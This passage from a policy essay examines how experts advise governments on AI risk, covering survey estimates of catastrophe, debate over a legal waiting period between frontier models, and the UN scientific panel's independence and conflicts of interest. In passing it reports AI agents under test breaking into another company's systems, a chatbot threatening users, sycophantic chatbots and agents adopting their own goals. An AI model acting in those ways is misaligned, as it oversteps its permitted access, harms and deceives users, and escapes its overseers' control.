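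The Forecasting Research Institute used a much higher threshold when it surveyed its standing panel of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in May and June 2026. It asked how likely AI was to directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster.

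| Survey | Outcome | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **AI researchers, 2023** | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% (median) |
| **Saeri and colleagues, late 2025** | A million deaths, $100 billion lost or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities, within five years | 21.5% (mean) |
| **Forecasting Research Institute, 2026** | AI kills more than 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
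| **Forecasting Research Institute, 2026** | An AI-driven event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, by 2050 | 62% (median) |

The last two rows come from the same panel in the same survey, so much of the variation between headlines comes from differing definitions of disaster. When a minister asks for "the risk from AI", an adviser should first find out which disaster the minister means.

Experts disagree even when they answer the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%. Some views lie outside that range. In *The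 Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) say they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the whole story of AI destroying humanity.

Even a single expert can give two different estimates. Bensinger and colleagues quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at 10%. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. Both answers may be honest if he lowered the first to allow for the views of less worried colleagues, or if the two cover different periods. But a minister would want to know whether an estimate had been adjusted in this way and what period it covered.

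The uncertainty is therefore far from low by Pielke's test. A minister who would restrict AI development at a 1% risk and one who would do so only at 20% could each find distinguished experts to support them.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster might justify a number to a sceptic. The first is past experience, which insurers use to estimate the risk of car accidents, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small ones and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics. The third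 is judgement, and the estimates vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a minister cannot rely on forecasters' track records to decide whose estimate of a rare catastrophe to trust. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they predict, but one never gives a figure below 1%, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, however, this habit affects only one forecast in a hundred and worsens the score very little each time. On the logarithmic score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, the two forecasters' averages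 differ by about 0.0001, while individual scores vary far more by chance. It would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably who was better.

The argument holds for very small risks but is weaker for larger ones. By the same rough formula, the number of forecasts needed grows with 1/p⁴, where p is the lowest probability the forecaster will give. If p is 25%, this comes to 4⁴ = 256, so a few hundred forecasts might be enough. A good record can therefore rule out a general habit of gross exaggeration, but not the more relevant possibility that the forecaster exaggerates only about AI.

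Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that limits people's freedom should be able to justify the limits to them, and that it can't do so with a risk estimate nobody can explain. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since broadened their argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being like a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and they plan a book for 2027. The newer position gives governments something to plan around, but it is also easier to challenge. In 2024 they only had to show that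 other people's forecasts were poor. Now they are making their own forecast of how AI will develop, and sceptics can ask what justifies it.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities. Hickman argues that they make forecasters accountable, because others can see who keeps making accurate predictions about AI progress, and that they work well alongside scenarios and other tools. This is a good defence of forecasts that can be checked within a few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour. It does little to support forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive to check them if they came true.

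A reader of the 2024 essay made a stronger objection. If nobody can say how large the risk is, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and governments should also want policies that work if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this by saying that the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That principle is respectable but political, so an argument that began with the reliability of forecasts has become one about values. Someone else could put the burden on companies that want to expose everyone to a new danger, as regulators do with medicines.

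Lohn takes a middle position and asks for more than one number. If you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one of its six sides has a star and at most four do. Lohn calls the lower figure, one in six, Belief, which is the strength of the evidence for something. The upper figure, four in six, is Plausibility, which is whatever the evidence against it leaves open. The gap between them is ignorance. Someone who guesses from the three visible sides alone will say one in three, which doesn't show that the other three sides are unseen.

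Two experts who both put the chance of catastrophe at 25% may know very different amounts. One may be 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain that there won't be one. The other may be 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain that there won't be one and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. Counting only what the second expert knows, the evidence for catastrophe is 0.1 out of 0.4, or 25%. Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. A minister who learned of the 99.6% ignorance would still have to decide what to do about it, but she would know that funding research might be worth more than polling another hundred experts.

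Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should put a figure from one of these surveys into a cost-benefit calculation as if it were an actuarial estimate. But ministers who ignore the figures still have to act on some estimate of the risk, even if they estimate that it is negligible.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the science that experts from many countries wrote for governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that turn out to work badly, but waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. The regulators Jasanoff studied had much the same problem with pesticides and food additives. It is worse with AI because companies may be selling a much more capable model by the time researchers have thoroughly studied an earlier one.

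Two groups of researchers have drawn different lessons from this. The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and many colleagues, including Narayanan, want AI policy to draw on evidence and to generate more of it. They particularly want to know AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. In 2025 they recommended that governments encourage companies to test models before release, require them to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

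In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry about governments demanding too much evidence before they act. They criticise an earlier article in which Bommasani's group said that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is lopsided, partly because companies choose what to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on it. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before its crew was killed on the tenth.

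They add that industries have often called for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s. They also note that five of the seventeen people who wrote the earlier article had ties to AI companies that it did not disclose. Readers should have been told about those ties, though the ties don't show that the article's argument is wrong. Bommasani's group has itself since warned that tobacco and oil companies exploited uncertainty to delay regulation.

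The two groups agree on a good deal. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for regulation that would help governments find out about AI's risks. They distinguish such process rules, which might make a company test its models and report what it finds, from substantive rules, which would limit what it may build or sell. Most of what Bommasani's group recommends is also about process. Both groups think it is a mistake to wait for proof of harm before requiring disclosure, because without disclosure that proof may never be found.

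They differ mainly over costly substantive rules. Better evidence can't end that disagreement, because somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on which mistake would be worse. Process rules also take time to produce results, and companies keep building in the meantime.

### Whether the law should make AI companies wait

In November 2026 Amodei proposed that when a company develops a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, the law should stop it for a time from using that model to improve future models. According to the proposal, which Lifland quotes, the wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models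 as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) interprets the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of how much pressure investors put on AI companies.

Suppose a minister asks her advisers whether to put the 60 to 90 days into law. Her question contains at least four others.

| Kind of question | What the minister needs to know | What advisers can tell her |
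|---|---|---|
| **Fact** | How much is AI already speeding up AI research? | A fair amount, with good evidence from at least one company |
| **Forecast** | How much time would the wait gain, and how much safer would that make people? | A few months by one model, with no good estimate of the gain in safety |
| **Option** | What else could the law require? | Several alternatives, some of them much stricter |
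| **Value** | How much delay is a given reduction in risk worth, and who should decide? | What different people think, and why |

The factual question of how much AI speeds up AI development is the easiest to settle. The Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The finding covers only one company, but further measurements could settle the matter for others, and people who disagree on other questions could accept the results.

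Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped pacing might gain a year or two, but Gould and Bostock don't think his proposals would. The two estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the AI Futures Project's model.

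Nobody knows how much a delay of a few months would reduce the risk. A minister could not estimate it from the gap between the LEAP survey's slow and rapid scenarios, because a four-month delay would not turn rapid progress into slow progress. For this decision, the total risk matters less than how much the law would change it, and none of the surveys measured that change.

Small differences in how much a delay reduces the risk can reverse the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, and that the delay reduces that chance to 9.9%. The delay then saves 0.1% of 800 million, or 800,000 lives on average. Suppose also that AI will lead to medicines that save 3 million lives a year, and that the delay postpones them by four months, so 1 million people die whom the medicines would have saved. The delay then does slightly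 more harm than good. If it reduces the risk to 9.8% instead, it saves 1.6 million lives and is clearly worthwhile. No forecaster can tell 9.9% from 9.8%. The calculation also counts every death equally, which is a value judgement that many people would reject. Some think it is far worse for a civilisation to collapse than for the same number of people to die in hospitals over many years, and others would give priority to people who are ill today.

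Pielke's four kinds of adviser would give the minister very different help. A pure scientist would send her a paper on how fast AI models are improving. It might be excellent, but it wouldn't mention waiting periods.

A science arbiter would answer her questions. If she asked how much time a 60-day wait would gain, the arbiter could say about four months, according to the one model behind the published estimates, and warn her that the true figure might be very different. If she asked whether 60 days was long enough, the arbiter would have to ask what the wait was meant to achieve.

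She could easily find issue advocates. Amodei would tell her to pass the law, and Lifland would tell her to pass it, lengthen the wait and start negotiating with China. Häggström would tell her to halt AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning implies that she should leave AI development unrestricted and look for measures that help whatever the level of risk. All of them are open about what they want, so she can ask for their premises and take into account that Amodei runs an AI company. An adviser who told her that "the science supports a 60-day wait" would be a stealth issue advocate, because no scientific finding shows that the wait should be 60 days.

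An honest broker would show her what else she could do. She could leave companies to set their own waits, as Anthropic has, or require a much longer wait. She could cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which Lifland prefers to letting the government block models that become too capable without becoming safer. She could also try to negotiate an international pause. For each option, the broker would set out the likely delay, the benefits people would have to wait for, what rival countries might do, and who would gain power. A good broker would also raise choices she hadn't thought of, such as whether to let states pass stricter laws if her country is a federation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that US states should mostly be free to do so, and that obeying the new law should not protect companies from being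 sued.

The minister needs most of this help, and no single role provides it. An arbiter can give her METR's finding but can't tell her which options to consider. A broker's list will be less useful if nobody has checked the figures in it. Hearing from several advocates who disagree can show her what is at stake for different people better than a neutral table can. The same adviser might even take several roles in one meeting, giving the estimates, then setting out the options, and offering a personal recommendation only if she asks.

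The proposed wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and defining "significantly" doesn't fit neatly into any of the adviser's roles. If the threshold is high, a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, each just below it. Lifland's projection generously assumes that the wait would apply to every improvement, however small. A low threshold would hold up routine work that endangers nobody. Engineers know which tests can detect a real jump in ability, but how large a jump should trigger the law depends on how much risk and delay the country will accept. Defining an "adverse health effect" of ozone raises the same kind of question, and Jasanoff's evidence suggests that the minister's officials and advisers would do best to define "significantly" together.

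## How international scientific panels on AI define their role

Two international bodies advise governments on the science of AI, and both have promised not to tell them which policies to adopt. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly established in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, chaired the latest edition of the report and co-chairs the panel.

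Formally, both bodies are close to Pielke's science arbiter, except that they can raise dangers nobody has asked about. Their members have had to decide for themselves where science ends and policy begins, and the UN panel has sometimes crossed the boundary it set.

### Two mandates

More than 30 people wrote the second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback on the draft. Senior researchers, civil society groups and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also commented on it. The writers had "full discretion" over the content, and they make no specific policy recommendations.

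Several contributors publicly disagree with one another. The writing group included Sayash Kapoor, as well as Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who have argued over how much evidence governments should demand before restricting AI. Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. The published text doesn't commit any of them individually, but a finding that survived comments from all of them is more credible than one from a like-minded group. The rule against recommendations probably helped to make the report possible, because they could hardly have agreed on how long AI companies should wait between models.

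The first edition, in 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment. The writers narrowed the second to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems. Bengio writes in the foreword that they did so because uncertainty is high in this area, which makes careful analysis especially useful, and because the UN panel can look at the wider picture. This division of labour is sensible, but it is also a choice about which harms to put in front of ministers. Somebody who reads only this report will learn a lot about cyberattacks and loss of control and little about biased hiring software. Jasanoff's point that scientists' values enter through what they choose to study applies here, and the writers dealt with it about as well as they could, by stating their choice and the reasons for it near the beginning.

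The UN panel has a broader mandate, set out in General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Assembly told the panel to issue "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Each year the panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report". It may also issue shorter thematic briefs if it thinks they are needed.

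The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, recommended the 40 members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Euronews (2026) quotes Guterres as saying that the panel would let all countries engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. Of the three tests of advice, this concerns legitimacy. Developing countries complained in the climate panel's early years that few of their scientists took part, and the Assembly avoided a repeat by requiring geographical balance and one co-chair from a developing country. Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize, holds that post.

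In the resolution, governments also limited the panel to the non-military domain, so its members left autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse out of their first report. This boundary is more diplomatic than scientific, because armed forces and terrorists might use the same model for much the same purpose.

Neither body is charged with setting out policy options in detail. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, a summary of a February 2026 discussion, records that Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, both noted that a "policy-options" layer is missing between scientific evidence and legislation. Pielke has wanted institutions to set out such options since 2007.

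### The comparison with the climate panel

The UN gave its AI panel a very different relationship with governments from that of its climate panel, the IPCC, which is the obvious model for a scientific body that serves many governments. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers line by line, while experts remain responsible for the science. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years and adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

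The AI panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. No government approved the text. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states in its disclaimer that it had full discretion over what to include, and in its FAQ that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

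This independence came partly from a dispute. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says the bloc wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel's members to work out their own procedures.

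The AI panel did not need line-by-line approval for its statement that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, which can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, will follow instructions. If it had, the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, would both have had to accept the sentence. They might have weakened or removed it, but if they had accepted it, neither could easily have dismissed it later. Working without such approval made the panel faster and more candid, which matters when a new model can make an old assessment obsolete. However, no government is committed to anything the panel found, and this could be a serious drawback if countries ever try to negotiate a treaty.

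The International AI Safety Report falls somewhere in between. Government nominees read the draft, which gives officials some warning of its contents and a chance to correct mistakes, but their governments don't have to agree with the result.

Some critics think the UN panel is less independent of governments than it looks. A week after the panel's report was published, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that it was unclear whether governments could filter the panel's work. The panel's disclaimer and FAQ largely answer that question. But governments have other kinds of influence. They appoint the panel's members, three governments help pay for its work, and the General Assembly can decide in 2027 whether it continues on its present terms. Like other boundary organisations, the panel depends on politicians' continued support.

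Tucker and colleagues also worry about the secretariat, because the UN office that coordinates it, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, has its own policy agenda. Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to give the job to this office alone and wanted expertise from across the UN. The arrangement looks like a compromise. The office coordinates the work, two other UN agencies contribute staff, and the people who helped with drafting answer to the panel on substance.

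Their complaint about disagreement is harder to answer. The panel describes its job as documenting both consensus and disagreement, although the Assembly's resolution doesn't mention disagreement. Its members published a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every detail. On economics, they show how far apart experts are, with forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. On loss of control, they write that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, but give no comparable range. Experts disagree at least as much about this risk as about productivity, so a minister needed a range here too.

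### Findings, options and calls for action

The panel promised not to prescribe, but its preliminary report and first thematic brief both contain calls for action as well as findings and options. The brief came out on 21 September 2026, after an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), summarises the brief and quotes two panel members.

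| | Preliminary report, July | Release on the brief, September |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding** | AI companies largely design the safety tests that they themselves have to pass | Stopping this incident is no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents |
| **Option** | Four ways to release a model, from closed to fully open, with the effect of each on misuse | Practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting |
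| **Call for action** | Agentic AI "demands action" | "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones" |

Most of the preliminary report consists of findings, but some of them already favour a policy. The sentence about "no scientific guarantees" is true, but it is also true that nobody has proved that today's agents will escape control. The first statement suggests that developers should have to demonstrate safety, and the second that critics should have to demonstrate danger. Mazur's question about Love Canal had the same problem. The panel could have printed both statements, as the September brief nearly did.

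The report comes closest to honest brokering in its table of four ways to release a model. For each way, the members set out what outsiders can inspect, how much control they gain and how well the developer can prevent misuse, so a minister could choose according to her own priorities. In the entry for closed models, however, the members write that the developer's ability to prevent misuse is at its maximum "but currently insufficient". This is a judgement about acceptable risk, because whether a safeguard is sufficient depends on how much misuse a country will tolerate.

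Elsewhere the members narrow the choice of policies. They argue against banning all minors from generative AI, because a ban would block useful applications in education and health care and wouldn't protect adults. They write that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. They also call for action on AI agents and say that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting must ensure that society does not build systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm". Taken literally, this would rule out many systems, including some that the panel elsewhere recommends for cyberdefence.

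By Pielke's definition this is stealth issue advocacy, even if the members didn't intend it. The term is harsh for a few sentences, most of them so general that Amodei and Häggström could both agree with them. But the sentences are still prescriptive, and the members had promised not to write anything prescriptive.

It is safer for a scientific panel to say that something "may help". The UN panel says this of the Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed as a way to help poorer countries build computing capacity. Readers don't always notice such qualifications. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* treats the fund as the panel's "proposed response" and criticises it on that basis. The panel also calls a UN-based forum a promising place for governments, scientists and AI companies to talk. The forum may well be promising, but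 the panel should expect some suspicion when it recommends the UN, because it is a UN body itself.

Some of the UN's own publicity went further than the report. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) fairly presented it as evidence and options, but Dickinson's *AI explained* (2026), for the same service, ran under the headline "Why the world needs to act now". According to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), Ressa said at the launch that the risks were already "too high". An arbiter can say how high a risk is, but calling it "too high" also requires a view about how much risk to accept.

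Judging by the release, the September brief was more careful about uncertainty. It separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat uncertainty as a reason to think that people will stay in control. The July sentence about guarantees lacked this balance. The release is less restrained elsewhere. It describes the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling", which is a large conclusion to draw from one incident, even with the wider research that the panel reviewed.

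The brief's most consequential boundary work is its suggestion that AI safety may now be a question of collective security as well as corporate governance, because this affects who should decide. If a break-in by AI agents is a problem of corporate governance, the company's board and perhaps a regulator should deal with it. Collective security is the responsibility of governments and, at the UN, of the Security Council. No experiment can show which description is right. The suggestion is also surprising because the panel is not allowed to discuss military uses of AI.

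The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York. This made the brief more relevant, because leaders could read it in the week they were discussing AI. It may also have made the brief less credible, since, as Oweke points out, thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Still, this seems a reasonable use of the panel's freedom to choose its own subjects, because an arbiter might have had to wait a long time for a government to ask about the incident.

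### A definition without people

The UN's scientific panel had to define AI before assessing it. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition looks neutral but hides the people who build the systems.

The argument depends on comparing definitions of AI. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". In 2023 it replaced that phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has similar wording, but describes AI as "designed to operate" with some autonomy, which at least implies a designer. The UN panel's definition mentions neither objectives nor design, and describes AI as machine systems that, broadly speaking, "perceive, learn and act".

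Salvaggio thinks this carries over into how the panel describes harm. The members write, for instance, that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering and agreeing with users. In Salvaggio's account, companies strengthened this tendency by training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and executives released the result. The difference matters for policy because a government might pay for research into flattery if it is something that happens to chatbots, but fine the company if it results from a design decision. Jasanoff found regulators and companies fighting over terms such as "peer review" for much the same reason.

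There is still a good case for the panel's definition. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and training can produce behaviour that developers neither wanted nor expected. In September the panel warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. It could hardly have said so if its definition had stipulated that people set the goals. A broad definition also stops a company from escaping a rule by arguing that nobody chose the system's objective. The definition can describe what a system does and leave the manufacturer's duties to another clause.

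Salvaggio also overstates how far people are missing from the report. The members write that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and that many decisions about safeguards and release therefore "sit inside private firms". They call design and deployment decisions "the primary drivers of harm", which Salvaggio quotes with approval. Salvaggio attributes the definition partly to Bengio's concern with existential risk, but offers no evidence from the drafting.

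The criticism is stronger against individual sentences than against the definition. "Companies trained chatbots to please users, and the chatbots became sycophantic" is as scientific as what the panel wrote, and it includes the companies' role. Salvaggio suggests the climate panel as an example, since its reports state year after year that human activity is warming the planet, and few scientists think naming the cause has made the reports less neutral.

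### Members' ties and donors

Resolution 79/325 requires candidates for the panel to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and to keep doing so if appointed. It does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of individual members' interests in the preliminary report. They stress that this is not evidence of capture, but they think the public is being asked to trust the members simply because they are scientists.

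Tucker and colleagues compare three ways of handling conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues recommend the first approach, along with a committee that can make members step aside from particular topics. The UN already has some safeguards. According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), it assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. But outsiders can't check these safeguards, and publishing the declarations would be little burden on the panel.

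Oweke counts four of the panel's 40 members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. That is a small share, but the panel is supposed to assess these companies' products, and governments widely agreed during the negotiations that it should be independent of them. Excluding such members would also have a drawback, since AI companies, as the panel itself notes, can see far more of their own systems than anyone else can.

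The panel also depends on the companies for evidence. Tucker and colleagues observe that its members warn against companies testing their own products but rely heavily on results from developers and organisations close to those developers. The section on cyberattacks, for example, draws on Anthropic's announcement about its own model. Often there is no better source. In this case, an outside organisation, Mozilla, also reported on using the model to find flaws in its web browser. The panel could still tell readers which results an outsider has confirmed.

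The panel's donors have caused a separate dispute. The panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth, but gives no amounts or conditions. In September 2026 the British newspaper Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation which alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ahmed, the UN afterwards acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. An acknowledged conflict doesn't show that anybody changed a finding. It is also unclear how such a tie would influence the panel, since a donor might want an AI company to prosper or might have funded it out of worry about AI. But the acknowledgement strengthens the case for publishing declarations, because readers should not have to learn about members' ties from a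 newspaper.

Finding experts with no ties may be impossible. One of Tucker's co-authors, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. The website that published their criticism, and Salvaggio's, has received money from the Omidyar Network. The authors and the editor disclosed these ties, which is roughly what they are asking the panel to do.

### Bengio's several roles

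Bengio is a clear example of the problem of multiple roles. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists him as a professor at the Université de Montréal, the founder of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and the co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit he also founded. According to Kahl, Bengio also advises the European Union and the Canadian government on AI and sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research programme. He also has strong public views about what governments should do.

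Sometimes he and his interviewers keep his roles as chair and researcher apart. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch of the February report, twice notes that he is speaking as a researcher. The first note accompanies his claim that an international agreement is in countries' rational interest. The second accompanies his answer, "I really don't know", when asked whether anyone will solve the problem of aligning AI with human intentions before it transforms the world. The interview has no such note beside his remark that slow progress on safeguards "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", which became the headline. A reader would naturally take that remark as the chair's conclusion, although it is closer to a call for action than his answer about alignment is.

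On 23 September, two days after the panel's brief came out, Bengio went much further in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He said that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. He wanted governments to license the most advanced AI and require liability insurance, and developers to prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. In Pielke's terms he was acting as an issue advocate, and not a stealth one, since he openly stated the policies he wanted.

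In the published text, Bengio does not say whether he is addressing the council as the panel's co-chair, as the head of LawZero or as a citizen. His speech and the panel's brief both compare AI with aviation and medicine, and both discuss incident reporting and independent scrutiny. The panel had reviewed these as approaches from other fields, whereas Bengio presented them as demands. He told the council that the dangers were "real and imminent", while also saying that the future was uncertain and debated. The panel had declined to predict a severe loss of control, but a diplomat who heard the speech could easily have attributed the word "imminent" to the panel.

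David Nutt's lecture in 2009 caused the same confusion. Under the British principles of 2010, advisers should make clear in what capacity they are speaking. These principles don't bind the UN, but Bengio could have met that standard with one sentence at the start of his speech. Such a sentence would not have satisfied Alan Johnson, who dismissed Nutt for campaigning at all.

Nobody has tested how much the speech affected the panel's credibility. In the experiments on advocacy, people reacted most strongly when a supposedly neutral source surprised them. Bengio's opinions are well known, so officials who already discount his work because of them may not discount it further. The speech poses a greater risk to the other 39 members, who may not agree with it.

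Kahl also raises questions about money. In April 2025 the British government gave notice that it would award Mila a £720,000 contract without competition, and the first reason it gave was the institute's "unique relationship" with Bengio as chair of the International AI Safety Report. The report lists five people from Mila in its secretariat, which fits Kahl's account that the contract was meant to employ staff who answered to the chair. The law required the government to assess conflicts of interest before it signed. When a member of the House of Lords asked it to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law only required confirmation that the assessment existed.

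The other case involves the Alignment Project, whose advisory board Bengio joined in July 2025. The programme later gave LawZero a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months for a project he leads. That is about 2.6% of the £27 million the programme had by February 2026, and the money goes to the organisation, not to him personally. Another Lords question, in October 2026, concerned the board's role in funding decisions, its members' declared interests and any recusals. The government replied that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions", but did not address declarations or recusals.

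The reply removes the most serious suspicion, that Bengio could have helped to choose his own project. A smaller one remains, because advisers who guide a programme's research priorities could still favour the kind of work they do themselves. Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions, not allegations against Bengio, and asks only that each institution consider an expert's other roles where they are relevant to the job it is giving him. The government could have met most of this modest request by publishing a one-page summary of its assessment.

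Several people also held roles in both bodies, which makes the bodies' agreement weaker evidence for a minister. Bengio led both, and at least two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The panel also cites that report for several of its most important conclusions, including that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill and that existing instruments for governing AI are insufficient. Those conclusions may well be right, but the two documents are not independent sources for them.

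## Evaluators, company staff and campaigners as advisers on AI risk

The international panels get much of their evidence from AI companies and from the organisations that test the companies' models. Governments also hear directly from both, as well as from campaign groups and from policy fellows paid by outside donors. Evaluators claim to do little more than measure. Company leaders argue openly for policies that affect their businesses, while critics have accused campaigners and fellows of presenting policy advocacy as expertise.

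### Government institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit in 2023. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both test new models, often before release, for dangers such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and tell officials what they find, but neither makes rules.

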